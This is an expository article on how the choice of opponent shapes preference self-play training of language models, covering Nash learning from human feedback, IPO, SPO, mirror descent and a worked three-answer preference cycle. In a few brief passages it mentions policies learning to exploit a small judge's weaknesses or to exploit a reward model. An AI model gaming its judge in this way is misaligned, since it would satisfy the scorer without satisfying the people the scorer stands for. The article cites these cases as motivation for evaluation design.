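# Opponent choice in preference self-play for language models

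## The comparison game and the place of the opponent in it

Preference self-play methods train a language model on comparisons between answers. The model writes an answer to a prompt, a second answer comes from some other source, and a judge decides which is better. Training then makes winning answers more likely. These methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual technique for fitting chat models to what people like. In RLHF, a separate reward model learns to score answers, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. Preference self-play can skip the scores and use the comparisons directly.

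The opponent produces the second answer. Researchers have used as opponents the model that training started from, the current model, a blend of those two, older versions, a forecast of the next version, and groups of models. The choice of opponent determines what training converges to, and sometimes whether it converges at all.

### From two answers to one update

The model being trained is called the policy, written π, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. Training starts from a reference model μ, usually one that has already learned to imitate a collection of good answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The judge is represented by a preference function P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that answer y beats answer y′ on prompt x.

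*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) interprets P(y ≻ y′) as the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer answer y to answer y′. People could in principle judge each pair directly, but they would have to be available as soon as both answers were generated, so a neural network normally does the judging. Munos and colleagues prompted a language model to output 1 or 2 for the better of two summaries, converted its output into a number between 0 and 1, and trained it further on 92,820 human comparisons. Any such preference function must satisfy P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1, so an answer scores one half against itself.

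One round of their algorithm starts with a randomly drawn prompt x. The policy writes an answer y, and the opponent, π′, writes an answer y′. The preference function compares the two, and the policy's parameters θ move a small step in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\Big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\Big).$$

The first factor is the direction that makes y more probable, and the bracket sets the size and sign of the step. Without the last term, the bracket is +0.2 for an answer with a 0.7 chance of winning and −0.2 for one with a 0.3 chance. The last term pulls the policy back towards the reference μ by lowering the bracket whenever the policy gives y more probability than μ does, and τ sets its strength. Munos and colleagues chose τ = 0.008 for their summarisation runs. At that value, the term subtracts only about 0.006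 when the policy gives an answer twice the reference's probability, and cancelling a bracket of +0.2 takes a log-ratio of 25. A log-ratio that large is more plausible than it may seem, because it is a sum over all the words in the answer, so small shifts on each word add up.

The formula does not specify which policy generates y′. Munos and colleagues call this policy, π′, the "alternative policy" and let it vary between algorithms while the rest of the update stays the same. No gradient passes through the opponent's answer, so even when the opponent is the policy itself, the update treats it as fixed and changes only the probability of y.

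With a handful of possible answers one can do without the neural network and update the probabilities directly. Mirror descent, also known as multiplicative weights, multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its score:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi')\big).$$

Here P(y ≻ π′) is the average probability that y beats an answer from the opponent, η is the step size, and ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to one. The opponent is in the same position as before.

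### A game with three answers

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which users judge an assistant's replies to a question about the best way to spend a Sunday. Some prefer going outdoors (A) to reading a book (B), others prefer reading to watching television (C), and a third group prefers television to going outdoors. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, and the reference model is μ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so it recommends the outdoors in six replies out of ten and television in one. Each entry below is the probability that the answer on the left beats the opponent at the top.

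| Answer | A | B | C | Reference μ | Even mixture (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The win rate of one policy against another is the average probability that its answer beats the other's, with both answers drawn at random. A policy that always answers C has a win rate against μ of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.56. A mixed policy's win rate against an opponent is a weighted average of the entries in that opponent's column, so it cannot exceed the largest entry. The best response to an opponent is the policy with the highest win rate against it. The best response to μ is to always answer C, even though B beats C in 70% of comparisons.

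One mirror-descent step from μ with η = 1 shows how the opponent affects the update. With μ as the opponent, the policy moves to about (0.62, 0.27, 0.11), because B does worst against μ. With the even mixture as the opponent, the policy doesn't change, because every answer scores 0.50 and rescaling cancels the common factor. In self-play, the opponent is the current policy, which is still the reference at the first step. Self-play therefore takes the same first step as training against the reference, and the two methods differ from the second step on.

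Now let the opponent choose its answers too. One player picks π and receives the win rate P(π ≻ π′); the other picks π′ and receives one minus that. Munos and colleagues aim for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other policy beats it more than half the time. In the Sunday game it is the even mixture. As the last column of the table shows, every answer wins exactly half its comparisons against this mixture, and so does every mixture of answers. There is no other equilibrium. Suppose a policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Against it, A wins with probability 0.5 + 0.2(b − c), B with 0.5 + 0.2(c − a), and C with 0.5 + 0.2(a − b). The three differences sum to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive and the corresponding answer beats the policy.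 They are all zero only when a = b = c.

The equilibrium scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50 against the reference. The win rate against the starting model would therefore show no progress, even though training has turned a beatable policy into an unbeatable one.

Exploitability puts a number on that difference:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}P(\pi'\succ\pi)-\tfrac12 .$$

In the Sunday game, exploitability is 0.2 times the largest of b − c, c − a and a − b. It is zero for the even mixture, 0.06 for the reference (C beats it 56% of the time) and 0.20 for any policy that always gives the same answer. Many papers report the duality gap instead. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the best payoff any rival can get against π minus the worst payoff π can get against any rival. Without a penalty, these two payoffs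 are equally far above and below one half, so the duality gap is twice the exploitability, or 0.12 for the reference. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) states the goal of this kind of training as making that gap small against opponents that adapt, and calls this much harder than maximising a reward.

### Why one score per answer is not enough

No reward model can reproduce the Sunday game. The standard one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that y beats y′ to e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(y′)). To match the three majorities, it would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which cannot all be true. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument with four options, three of which form a cycle. The equilibrium in that example also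 gives each option in the cycle a probability of one third. The paper calls this equilibrium the minimax winner, a term from social choice theory.

Raters who are each consistent can still produce a cycle as a group. Munos and colleagues give an example with three raters: the first ranks C above A above B, the second B above C above A, and the third A above B above C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Two thirds is the most that consistent raters can produce in an even three-way cycle, because any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three links. The 0.7 in the Sunday game is slightly above this limit, so it must come from a judge that is itself inconsistent. Language models can be inconsistent in this way. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a test in which a judge model compares three models' answers to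 the same instruction, pair by pair. Some of the verdicts formed cycles in all four of the paper's groupings of stronger and weaker models.

How much cycles matter in practice is less settled. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. They then suppose that raters build their rankings at random, picking each next-best answer with probability proportional to a hidden weight, and show that with three or more raters the chance of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. But the cycle may involve only mediocre answers. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium is to give that answer alone, even if there is a cycle among the rest. Otherwise, the equilibrium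 must mix answers. The chance that such a winner exists also shrinks to zero in their model, but slowly, falling with three raters roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers.

All of this assumes random rankings, and real raters may agree with each other far more than random rankings do. Munos and colleagues give a small piece of evidence, from one task, that limiting a model to one score per answer loses little accuracy. On held-out human judgements of summaries, their preference model agreed with the raters about 78% of the time, and a reward model of the same size that gave each answer a single score agreed about 76% of the time. Swamy and colleagues note that when some reward function does explain the preferences, the minimax winner is the policy that maximises it, so aiming for an equilibrium sacrifices nothing in principle.

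Scores and comparisons can also favor different policies without any preference cycle, if the choice of policy is restricted. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers whose preferences a Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, with scores 0, log 9 and log 2. They allow only policies that give the first answer exactly twice the probability of the second. The policy with the highest average score (about 0.73) gives the first answer two thirds of the time and the second one third. A policy that always gives the third answer averages only 0.69, yet it wins 50 out of 99 comparisons against the higher-scoring policy. This matters because training nearly always keeps the policy close to a reference, which is a softer restriction of the same kind.

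### The penalty and the regularised game

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for holding the policy back. The preference model tends to be most accurate on answers like those of the reference, and a developer may want to stay near a model already known to be safe. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts weight on answers that the reference rarely gives. The regularised game of strength τ charges both players for it:

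$$P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu).$$

Each player pays for its own distance from the reference, and the other player receives what it pays, so the two payoffs still add up to one. Munos and colleagues prove that this game always has exactly one equilibrium. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, write it as a condition that the policy must meet with respect to itself:

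$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\mu(y)\,\exp\big(P(y\succ\pi)/\tau\big).$$

Solving this for the Sunday game with τ = 0.1 gives roughly (0.58, 0.17, 0.25). Always answering C now incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log 10 = 0.23, which outweighs its gain of 0.06 against the reference. The mixture (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) incurs a penalty of 0.024 and scores 0.476 against μ in the regularised game, so it loses.

In the original game, answer C wins 58% of comparisons against the penalised equilibrium (0.58, 0.17, 0.25), an exploitability of 0.08. This is worse than the reference's 0.06, even though the equilibrium beats the reference 52% of the time. Liu and Oikonomou's group note that, in general, an equilibrium of the regularised game no longer guarantees a win rate of one half against every rival. Chen (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, describes the resulting bias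 in the duality gap as unavoidable for methods that rely on the penalty. The bias shrinks as τ decreases. At τ = 0.008, the value used in the summarisation runs, the equilibrium of the Sunday game is about (0.35, 0.31, 0.34) and its exploitability falls below 0.01.

### The last model and the average model

Training produces a long series of models. The last iterate is the final model, and the average iterate is the mixture of all of them, which answers each prompt using a stored version picked at random. Many classical guarantees cover only the average. For example, Swamy and colleagues prove that a single learner playing against its own current version reaches an approximate equilibrium on average if it has no regret, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight.

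In the Sunday game, the average iterate and the last iterate can differ greatly in exploitability. Suppose a run repeatedly cycles through always answering A, always answering C and always answering B, spending a third of its time on each. Its average iterate is the even mixture, which has exploitability zero, but its last iterate has an exploitability of 0.20, whichever of the three models it is. Self-play can cycle in much the same way. Developers ship the last iterate because keeping and sampling from many copies of a large model takes too much memory, so researchers in this field work hard to prove guarantees about the last iterate.

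### Opponent, anchor and evaluation baseline

A preference method can use a second model in three roles. As the opponent, it supplies the answer that the policy's answer has to beat. As the anchor, it is the model from which the KL penalty measures the policy's divergence. As the evaluation baseline, it is used only to measure the result after training. A single SFT model often fills all three roles, which makes it hard to tell which role produced a given effect.

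The notation makes this worse. Munos and colleagues write μ for the anchor. Calandriello and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, write μ for the model that generated the training data, which acts as the opponent, and π^ref for the anchor. They do so because they discuss IPO (identity preference optimisation), a method in which the two can differ. IPO maximises

$$P(\pi\succ\mu)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^{\text{ref}}),$$

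with both models fixed in advance. Calandriello and colleagues point out that this is the payoff of one player in the regularised game when the other player never moves, since the other player's penalty is then a constant and drops out. Cai and colleagues put it from the side of the game: IPO's μ occupies the second player's seat but learns nothing, and so the method offers no protection against stronger rivals.

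The cleanest way to see the opponent's effect is to change the opponent and keep the anchor fixed. Munos and colleagues do this in their summarisation experiments, where every run starts from the same SFT model, keeps it as the anchor and uses the same τ. The opponent is the SFT model in one run, the current policy in another, and something between the two in others. Whether to move the anchor is a separate decision. COMAL moves it during training, each time to the equilibrium reached in the previous stage.

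Evaluation also uses opponents. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies a system that samples several answers and returns the highest-scoring one. It measures the probability that this answer beats an ordinary answer from a reference model, which it calls "the opponent against which the BoN policy is evaluated", although no policy was trained against it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) evaluates against eight opponents: the SFT model, the same model at four other randomness settings, and three off-the-shelf chat models. A wider panel makes it harder for a policy to look good by exploiting one opponent's quirks. It still does not measure exploitability, which is how badly a policy does against the opponent that is worst for it.

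The baseline can reverse a ranking even in the Sunday game. Against the reference, the penalised equilibrium at τ = 0.1 wins 52% and the even mixture wins 50%, so a policy that a rival can exploit ranks above the unexploitable even mixture.

Two other details are often confused with these three roles. The ½ that Munos and colleagues subtract in their update is a baseline only in the statistical sense. Subtracting it makes individual steps less noisy without changing the average step. The judge used in training can also differ from the judge used in evaluation. Munos and colleagues trained with a preference model of 3 billion parameters, then had PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model from Google, compare every pair of finished policies on 2,000 samples. A policy that had only learned to exploit the small judge's weaknesses would have found it harder to win under the large one.

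## Training against the fixed reference model

The simplest opponent is the model that training starts from, the reference μ. It serves as both opponent and anchor and stays fixed for the whole run. Munos and colleagues write β for the weight of the reference in the opponent mixture, so this is the case β = 1. They call the resulting model a best response to the SFT model.

### A target that stays still

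The policy maximises P(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π, μ). Because μ never changes, each answer has a fixed score, P(y ≻ μ), and the objective is the policy's average score minus the penalty. Giving an answer slightly more probability gains its score and costs τ log(π(y)/μ(y)), apart from a constant. At the optimum this trade is equally good for every answer, which gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\mu(y)\,\exp\big(P(y\succ\mu)/\tau\big).$$

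The condition for the equilibrium of the regularised game differs in one symbol. Its exponent contains P(y ≻ π), so the unknown policy appears on both sides. With a fixed reference model, everything on the right-hand side is set before training begins. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so training still has to approximate π\*, but the target does not change during training.

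Fixing the opponent turns the game into ordinary reward maximisation. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) formulates the objective as RLHF, with each answer's reward set to its expected probability of beating an answer from the reference model. Each answer then has a single score, as in a reward model, although the comparisons behind the scores may form cycles.

A developer can generate the fixed reference model's answers once, store them and reuse them in every later run. The reference may still have to stay in memory, because the KL penalty needs its probability for each new answer the policy writes. This is unnecessary if the policy's answers are also stored.

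Training against a fixed model is also stable. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse repeated rounds of training in which the comparison answers come partly from the latest model and partly from a fixed one. They prove that the rounds converge from any starting point if a certain sum stays below one. Only one term in the sum depends on people's preferences, and it is multiplied by the latest model's share of the answers. With a fixed opponent that term is zero, so the rounds converge rather than oscillate, even if preferences are cyclic, as long as the anchor keeps some weight on a fixed model.

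### The Sunday game against its own reference

Against μ, answers A, B and C score 0.54, 0.40 and 0.56, so without a penalty training moves towards a policy that always answers C. The table gives the optimum for several penalties. It also shows the effect of stopping an unpenalised run early, because after t mirror-descent steps of size η the policy is proportional to μ(y) exp(ηt P(y ≻ μ)), which is the penalised optimum for τ = 1/(ηt).

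| Penalty τ | Equivalent steps without penalty (η = 1) | Policy (A, B, C) | Win rate against μ | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, untrained | 0 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.500 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 10 | (0.75, 0.09, 0.15) | 0.530 | 0.13 |
| 0.008 | 125 | (0.33, 0.00, 0.67) | 0.553 | 0.07 |
| 0.005 | 200 | (0.10, 0.00, 0.90) | 0.558 | 0.16 |
| None | no limit | (0, 0, 1) | 0.560 | 0.20 |

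The win rate against μ rises from row to row, which is the only goal of this kind of training. Exploitability rises, falls and rises again. The dip at τ = 0.008 happens only because the policy, as it shifts from mostly A to mostly C, passes through a mixture of the two that no single rival beats by much. No policy along the way is less exploitable than the reference.

The final policy loses to B 70% of the time, yet training eliminates B first because B does badly against μ, which mostly recommends the outdoors. Keeping some B would help only against an opponent that often answers C, and μ answers C 10% of the time.

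Changing only the opponent has a large effect on exploitability. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium of the regularised game has an exploitability of 0.08, while training against the fixed reference model gives 0.13. At τ = 0.008, the equilibrium's exploitability is below 0.01, while training against the reference model gives 0.07.

### Offline IPO

IPO reaches this optimum from a stored dataset. Both answers in each pair come from a fixed model μ, a judge marks the winner y⁺ and the loser y⁻, and training minimises the average of

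$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y^+)\,\pi^{\text{ref}}(y^-)}{\pi(y^-)\,\pi^{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2,$$

where π^ref is the anchor. Each verdict pulls the winner's log-ratio to the anchor towards a point 1/(2τ) above the loser's. If one answer beats another with probability p, the pulls in the two directions average out to a gap of (p − ½)/τ. There is no reward model to train and no need to sample from the policy. Calandriello and colleagues give the minimiser as π^ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ), rescaled, which is the optimum above with the anchor written separately. If the pairs come from a collection of other models' answers, that collection is the opponent, whether or not anyone chose it as one.

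In the Sunday game, the judge's preferences form a cycle, so the loss cannot fit all of them. Its targets place A above B, B above C and C above A, each by 0.2 in units of 1/τ, but gaps around a loop must sum to zero. The loss weights each pair by how often it occurs. When both answers are drawn from μ, A meets B in 36% of pairs, A meets C in 12% and B meets C in 6%. (In the remaining 46% the two answers are the same.) At the minimum, A is 0.14 above B and C is 0.02 above A. B is therefore 0.16 below C, although the judge prefers B to C in 70% of comparisons. The reference seldom produces that pair, so the error adds little to the loss.

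In theory, an offline run and an online run with β = 1 have the same optimum. In the online run, the policy writes new answers and the judge compares them with the reference's, so even unusual answers are judged. Offline training uses judgments only of answers that μ wrote. Calandriello and colleagues warn that it can therefore produce a policy that chooses answers outside the data and still has a low loss. Keeping the anchor close to μ reduces this risk.

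### How the opponent settles the ranking

Training against a fixed opponent can also favor a less preferred answer when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose answer W beats both X and Y 55% of the time, while X beats Y 95% of the time. Against an opponent that gives each answer a third of the time, W scores 0.53 and X scores 0.63. The best response is X, even though W beats both other answers, because X beats Y by such a wide margin.

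Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for IPO. For any fixed distribution of comparison answers, there are preferences under which an answer that beats all others does not receive the highest probability. They use a uniform anchor, so the failure comes from the opponent alone. They also prove that for any given preferences with such a winner, training against some opponent gives the winner the highest probability. The opponent they construct puts more weight on answers that people prefer. In the example, an opponent that nearly always answers W would work, because W scores about 0.50 against it, while X and Y score about 0.45. But choosing that opponent requires knowing which answers people prefer, which is what training was meant to find out. A reference model that already writes good answers is a rough substitute.

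Chen and colleagues show that any fixed opponent gives the correct ranking if the preference for the better of two answers never weakens as they lie further apart in that ranking. The Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single score, meets this condition. Even then, the better answers may not stand out strongly enough.

### Saturation

As the policy improves, nearly all of its answers beat the reference, so the comparisons barely distinguish good answers from better ones. With a Bradley–Terry judge and a reference whose answers all have score 0, an answer with score 4 beats the reference 98.2% of the time, and an answer with score 5 beats it 99.3% of the time. The better answer would win 73% of direct comparisons between the two, but their win rates against the reference differ by only 1.1 percentage points. Against an opponent whose answers have score 4, their win rates would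 differ by 23.1 points, about twenty times as much.

Only differences between scores affect the update, because rescaling cancels whatever the scores have in common, but the penalty stays as strong as it was. With τ = 0.008, a score difference of 0.011 lets the ratio of the better answer's probability to the weaker one's rise to about four times its value under the reference. A difference of 0.231 would allow a factor of e²⁹. When the opponent is much weaker than the policy, the penalty therefore largely determines which of the good answers the policy gives, and a value of τ that is negligible early in the run becomes a constraint later.

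Noise adds to the problem when the judge returns verdicts instead of probabilities. Each of the two answers would need about 190 comparisons with the reference before the gap between their win rates equalled one standard error. About eight comparisons each would be enough against the stronger opponent.

A win probability cannot exceed one, so IPO's training signal flattens as the policy approaches that limit. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) counts this bound as an advantage of IPO over direct preference optimisation (DPO), a related method that trains on stored pairs but assumes the Bradley–Terry model. DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit, so it can overwhelm the KL penalty and let the policy drift too far, which IPO avoids.

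Chen and colleagues prove the reverse effect for Bradley–Terry preferences in which a small group of good answers is far above a long tail of bad ones. Moving the opponent's weight towards the better answers always widens the gaps among the good ones in the trained policy. They add that this makes the policy less varied, so a weak opponent has an advantage if diversity matters.

Saturation could explain why the model that Munos and colleagues trained with β = 1 lost to every other trained model in their comparison, but they did not test this explanation. In image generation, *OneReward* (2025) raises a different concern, that poor reference images make the comparisons too easy and the policy may then learn to exploit the reward. It therefore uses a running average of the policy's own past parameters as the opponent.

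### Stored answers under a pairwise judge

*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li et al., 2025) tested stored opponents on long-form writing. For each writing task, it kept answers from the starting model and from four stronger models: Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. During training, Qwen-Plus compared the policy's answer with a stored one and gave a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Language-model judges tend to favour the answer they see first, so the policy's answer was always placed second. This takes half as many comparisons as judging both orders, and it makes wins a little harder, which should delay saturation.

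In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained against several fixed sets of answers, and the results were scored on WritingBench, a writing benchmark with a different judge. The model scored 83.71 before this training.

| Stored opponent | WritingBench score after training |
|---|---|
| The starting model's own answers | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best available answer for each task | 82.51 |

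Lei and colleagues conclude that the starting model's answers cause rapid saturation and halt progress, but their scores give this claim little support. Training against those answers, the closest of the four settings to β = 1, gained three points and finished 0.18 behind the best setting, which is less than the 0.23 spread they report between repeated evaluations of the best setting. Only the strongest opponent left the model worse than it was before training. Lei and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the policy won at first, which made the judge's verdicts as uninformative as if the policy had almost always won.

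One method sorts each task's stored answers from worst to best and has the policy compete against the next answer each time it wins. Averaged over three writing benchmarks, this method scored 84.49, compared with 83.41 for training against the same answers in no particular order and 82.17 for the untrained model. The spread for the ordered version was 0.37, so the benefit of ordering is probably real but small. Training against the unordered answers accounted for slightly more than half of the total gain.

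The costs show why developers like stored opponents. Lei and colleagues built the dataset once, using about $609 of model access and 76 GPU-hours. Each training run then used about $54 in judging fees and 192 GPU-hours.

Storing a single answer per prompt changes the opponent slightly. In the Sunday game, the stored answer would be A for 60% of prompts, B for 30% and C for 10%. The best reply to A is C, to B is A, and to C is B, so a model that memorised the right reply to each prompt would answer C 60% of the time, A 30% and B 10%. A model that can't tell the prompts apart still faces the average of the stored answers, which is μ.

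### Opponents of different strengths in games

Board and card games allow finer control over an opponent's strength. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, 2025) had a 7-billion-parameter language model play six games, including Connect Four, Nim and a simplified poker. It played against a random player, itself, and Monte Carlo tree search, a program that chooses moves by simulating how the game might continue. The number of simulations ranged from 5 to 1,000. Their method, SCO-PAL, records 1,000 rounds of play, scores each move by how often it led to a win, and trains the model to prefer the moves that won at least about half the time.

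Before training, the model won 56.59% of its games against the random player and about half against itself. Against the search program, its win rate fell from 35.24% to 5.40% as the program grew stronger. Training on the games against itself gave the best model, raising its average win rate against the random player, the strongest search program, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 32.17% to 50.08%. Lopsided matches produced fewer distinct moves and a worse balance of good and bad ones. Resampling repeats existing moves without adding new ones. Using it to enlarge the data from the weakest search program made the trained model worse, and using it to match the balance of good and bad moves made the model worse still.

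Zhang and colleagues call their best-performing setting self-play, but the model played against its untrained self and was trained only afterwards, so its opponent was the reference model. The experiment therefore supports choosing an opponent of similar strength but doesn't show whether that opponent should keep changing. It also isn't preference training, because the rules decide who wins, there is no judge to fool, and a search program plays unlike any language model. Still, as in the writing experiment, a learner facing a strong opponent almost never won and learned little.

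### A fixed source of comparisons

The reference can also supply the second answer to improve exploration. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) start from an online version of DPO that draws both answers in each pair from the current policy, and draw one of them from the reference instead. They state that drawing both from the current policy can lead to too little exploration when the KL penalty is weak, even if the reference itself covers the good answers well. Their guarantee also holds if the second answer comes from any other fixed source or from a uniform mixture of all past policies.

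Xie and colleagues assume Bradley–Terry preferences, which rule out cycles. They use the comparisons to estimate one underlying score per answer, not to train the policy to beat the reference as such. Comparing against a fixed second answer puts the estimates on a common scale.

A fixed reference alone doesn't solve exploration. If the reference almost never writes the best answer, that answer is unlikely to appear on either side of the comparison. Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can then need a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. In their two-answer example, it can fail for about 260 rounds at a penalty weight of 0.02 and for about 134,000 at 0.01. They add a term to the loss that lowers the probability of reference answers already sampled, which pushes the policy towards answers the reference rarely gives.

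## Training against the current policy

In self-play proper, both answers come from the current version of the model being trained, a case Munos and colleagues write as β = 0. A policy wins half its comparisons against itself, so the average score stays at one half however good the answers get, which avoids the saturation that a fixed reference causes. But an answer's score depends on what the policy currently tends to write, and every update changes that.

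### The update

The greediest method would jump straight to the best response to the current policy. In the Sunday game, it would go from μ to always answering C, then B, then A, and back to C. Mirror descent takes a shorter step by charging for distance from the current policy π_t:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{P(\pi\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\Big\}.$$

This is the objective for training against a fixed reference, with π_t in place of μ and 1/η in place of τ. The solution therefore has the same form:

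$$\pi_{t+1}(y)=\frac{\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t)\big)}{Z_t},$$

where Z_t is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each step is a short run against a frozen copy of the policy, and the result then becomes the next copy.

### A lap of the Sunday game

The table follows this update from μ with η = 5 and no penalty towards the reference.

| Step | Policy (A, B, C) | Win rate against μ | Exploitability |
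|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.500 | 0.06 |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.17, 0.13) | 0.518 | 0.10 |
| 2 | (0.70, 0.09, 0.21) | 0.531 | 0.12 |
| 3 | (0.59, 0.05, 0.36) | 0.540 | 0.11 |
| 4 | (0.40, 0.04, 0.56) | 0.546 | 0.07 |
| 6 | (0.10, 0.07, 0.83) | 0.547 | 0.15 |
| 9 | (0.01, 0.49, 0.50) | 0.481 | 0.10 |
| 12 | (0.03, 0.92, 0.05) | 0.413 | 0.17 |
| 16 | (0.60, 0.40, 0.003) | 0.484 | 0.08 |

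The policy starts out giving mostly A. B loses to A, so its share shrinks, and C's share grows because it beats A. A also grows at first, while there is still some B for it to beat. By the third step B has almost gone and A is losing share to C. Once C dominates, B has the best score because it beats C. B's share rises from 0.04 and overtakes C's at the tenth step, after which A grows again because it beats B.

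Every policy in this sequence beats the one before it, because the update shifts probability towards answers that score above average against the previous policy. Yet the policy at step 12 loses to the starting model 59% of the time. The win rate against μ rises for five steps and then falls, so a run that stopped after three or four steps would look like steady progress.

The policy also never returns to quite the same place. After 16 steps A is at 0.60 again, but C has fallen from 0.10 to 0.003. This happens because the updates lower the product of the three probabilities, which is largest (1/27) at the even mixture. Each update multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by e^(b−c), e^(c−a) and e^(a−b), then rescales them to sum to one. The exponents sum to zero, so the multiplication doesn't change the product. The rescaling divides each probability by their sum, which is above one unless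 the policy is already at the equilibrium, so the product falls. It goes from 0.018 at the start to 0.009 after four steps and 0.0007 after sixteen. With smaller steps the policy spirals outwards more slowly, almost in a closed loop, but it never spirals inwards.

### Why the average converges

The average of the policies from step 0 to step 15 is (0.25, 0.41, 0.34), which has an exploitability of 0.02. Each of these policies has an exploitability of at least 0.06 on its own.

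The general argument takes a few lines. Take the logarithm of the update, add it up over T steps starting from μ, and write π̄ for the average policy. The scores add up to T times the score against π̄, which gives

$$P(y\succ\bar\pi)=\frac{1}{\eta T}\Big(\log\frac{\pi_{T+1}(y)}{\mu(y)}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log Z_t\Big).$$

A probability cannot exceed one, so log π_{T+1}(y) is at most zero. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and average one half under π_t, which caps log Z_t at η/2 + η²/8. Therefore

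$$P(y\succ\bar\pi)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\frac{\log(1/\mu(y))}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{8}.$$

If some answer kept beating the average policy by a wide margin, its probability would have grown past one. The bound does not constrain π_T, which may be anywhere on the loop.

With the best choice of η, the right-hand side shrinks as one over the square root of T, but for language models it starts out large. An answer of a few hundred words can have a probability of e^−300 under the reference. Guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.05 against such an answer would take about 60,000 steps. This is a worst case, and real runs may reach that level much sooner. But SPPO and INPO, two language-model methods based on this update, ran for only three rounds in the experiments described below.

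### Scoring answers within a batch

Classical methods for games of this kind train two learners against each other, which requires holding two models in memory and brings the instability of adversarial training. Swamy and colleagues use the symmetry of the comparison game to prove a guarantee for a single learner. If two learners start from the same policy and follow the same rule, they get the same scores, make the same updates and stay identical, so the second is redundant.

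Swamy and colleagues' algorithm, SPO (self-play preference optimisation), samples several attempts from the current policy, compares them, and rewards each with its win rate against the others. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then use that reward. In tasks without prompts, they kept a queue of 10 to 100 recent attempts and scored each new attempt against it. A chat model's answers to different prompts can't share a queue, because answers are only comparable if they respond to the same prompt. SPO therefore needs at least two answers per prompt, while a reward model can score a single answer.

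Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on choices among three options and on simulated robots, but not on language models. They compared it with a method that used a reward model, which they kept retraining on new preference judgments during the run. When the combined preferences of three groups of simulated raters formed a cycle, SPO came very close to the exact equilibrium, while the reward-model method always ended up choosing a single option. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk under a circular preference, in which each position loses to those slightly further round the circle and, within each slice, the position farther from the centre wins. During training, the robot's final position moved round in full circles. Its behaviour averaged over training matched the equilibrium, but any one saved version would head for one part of the circle.

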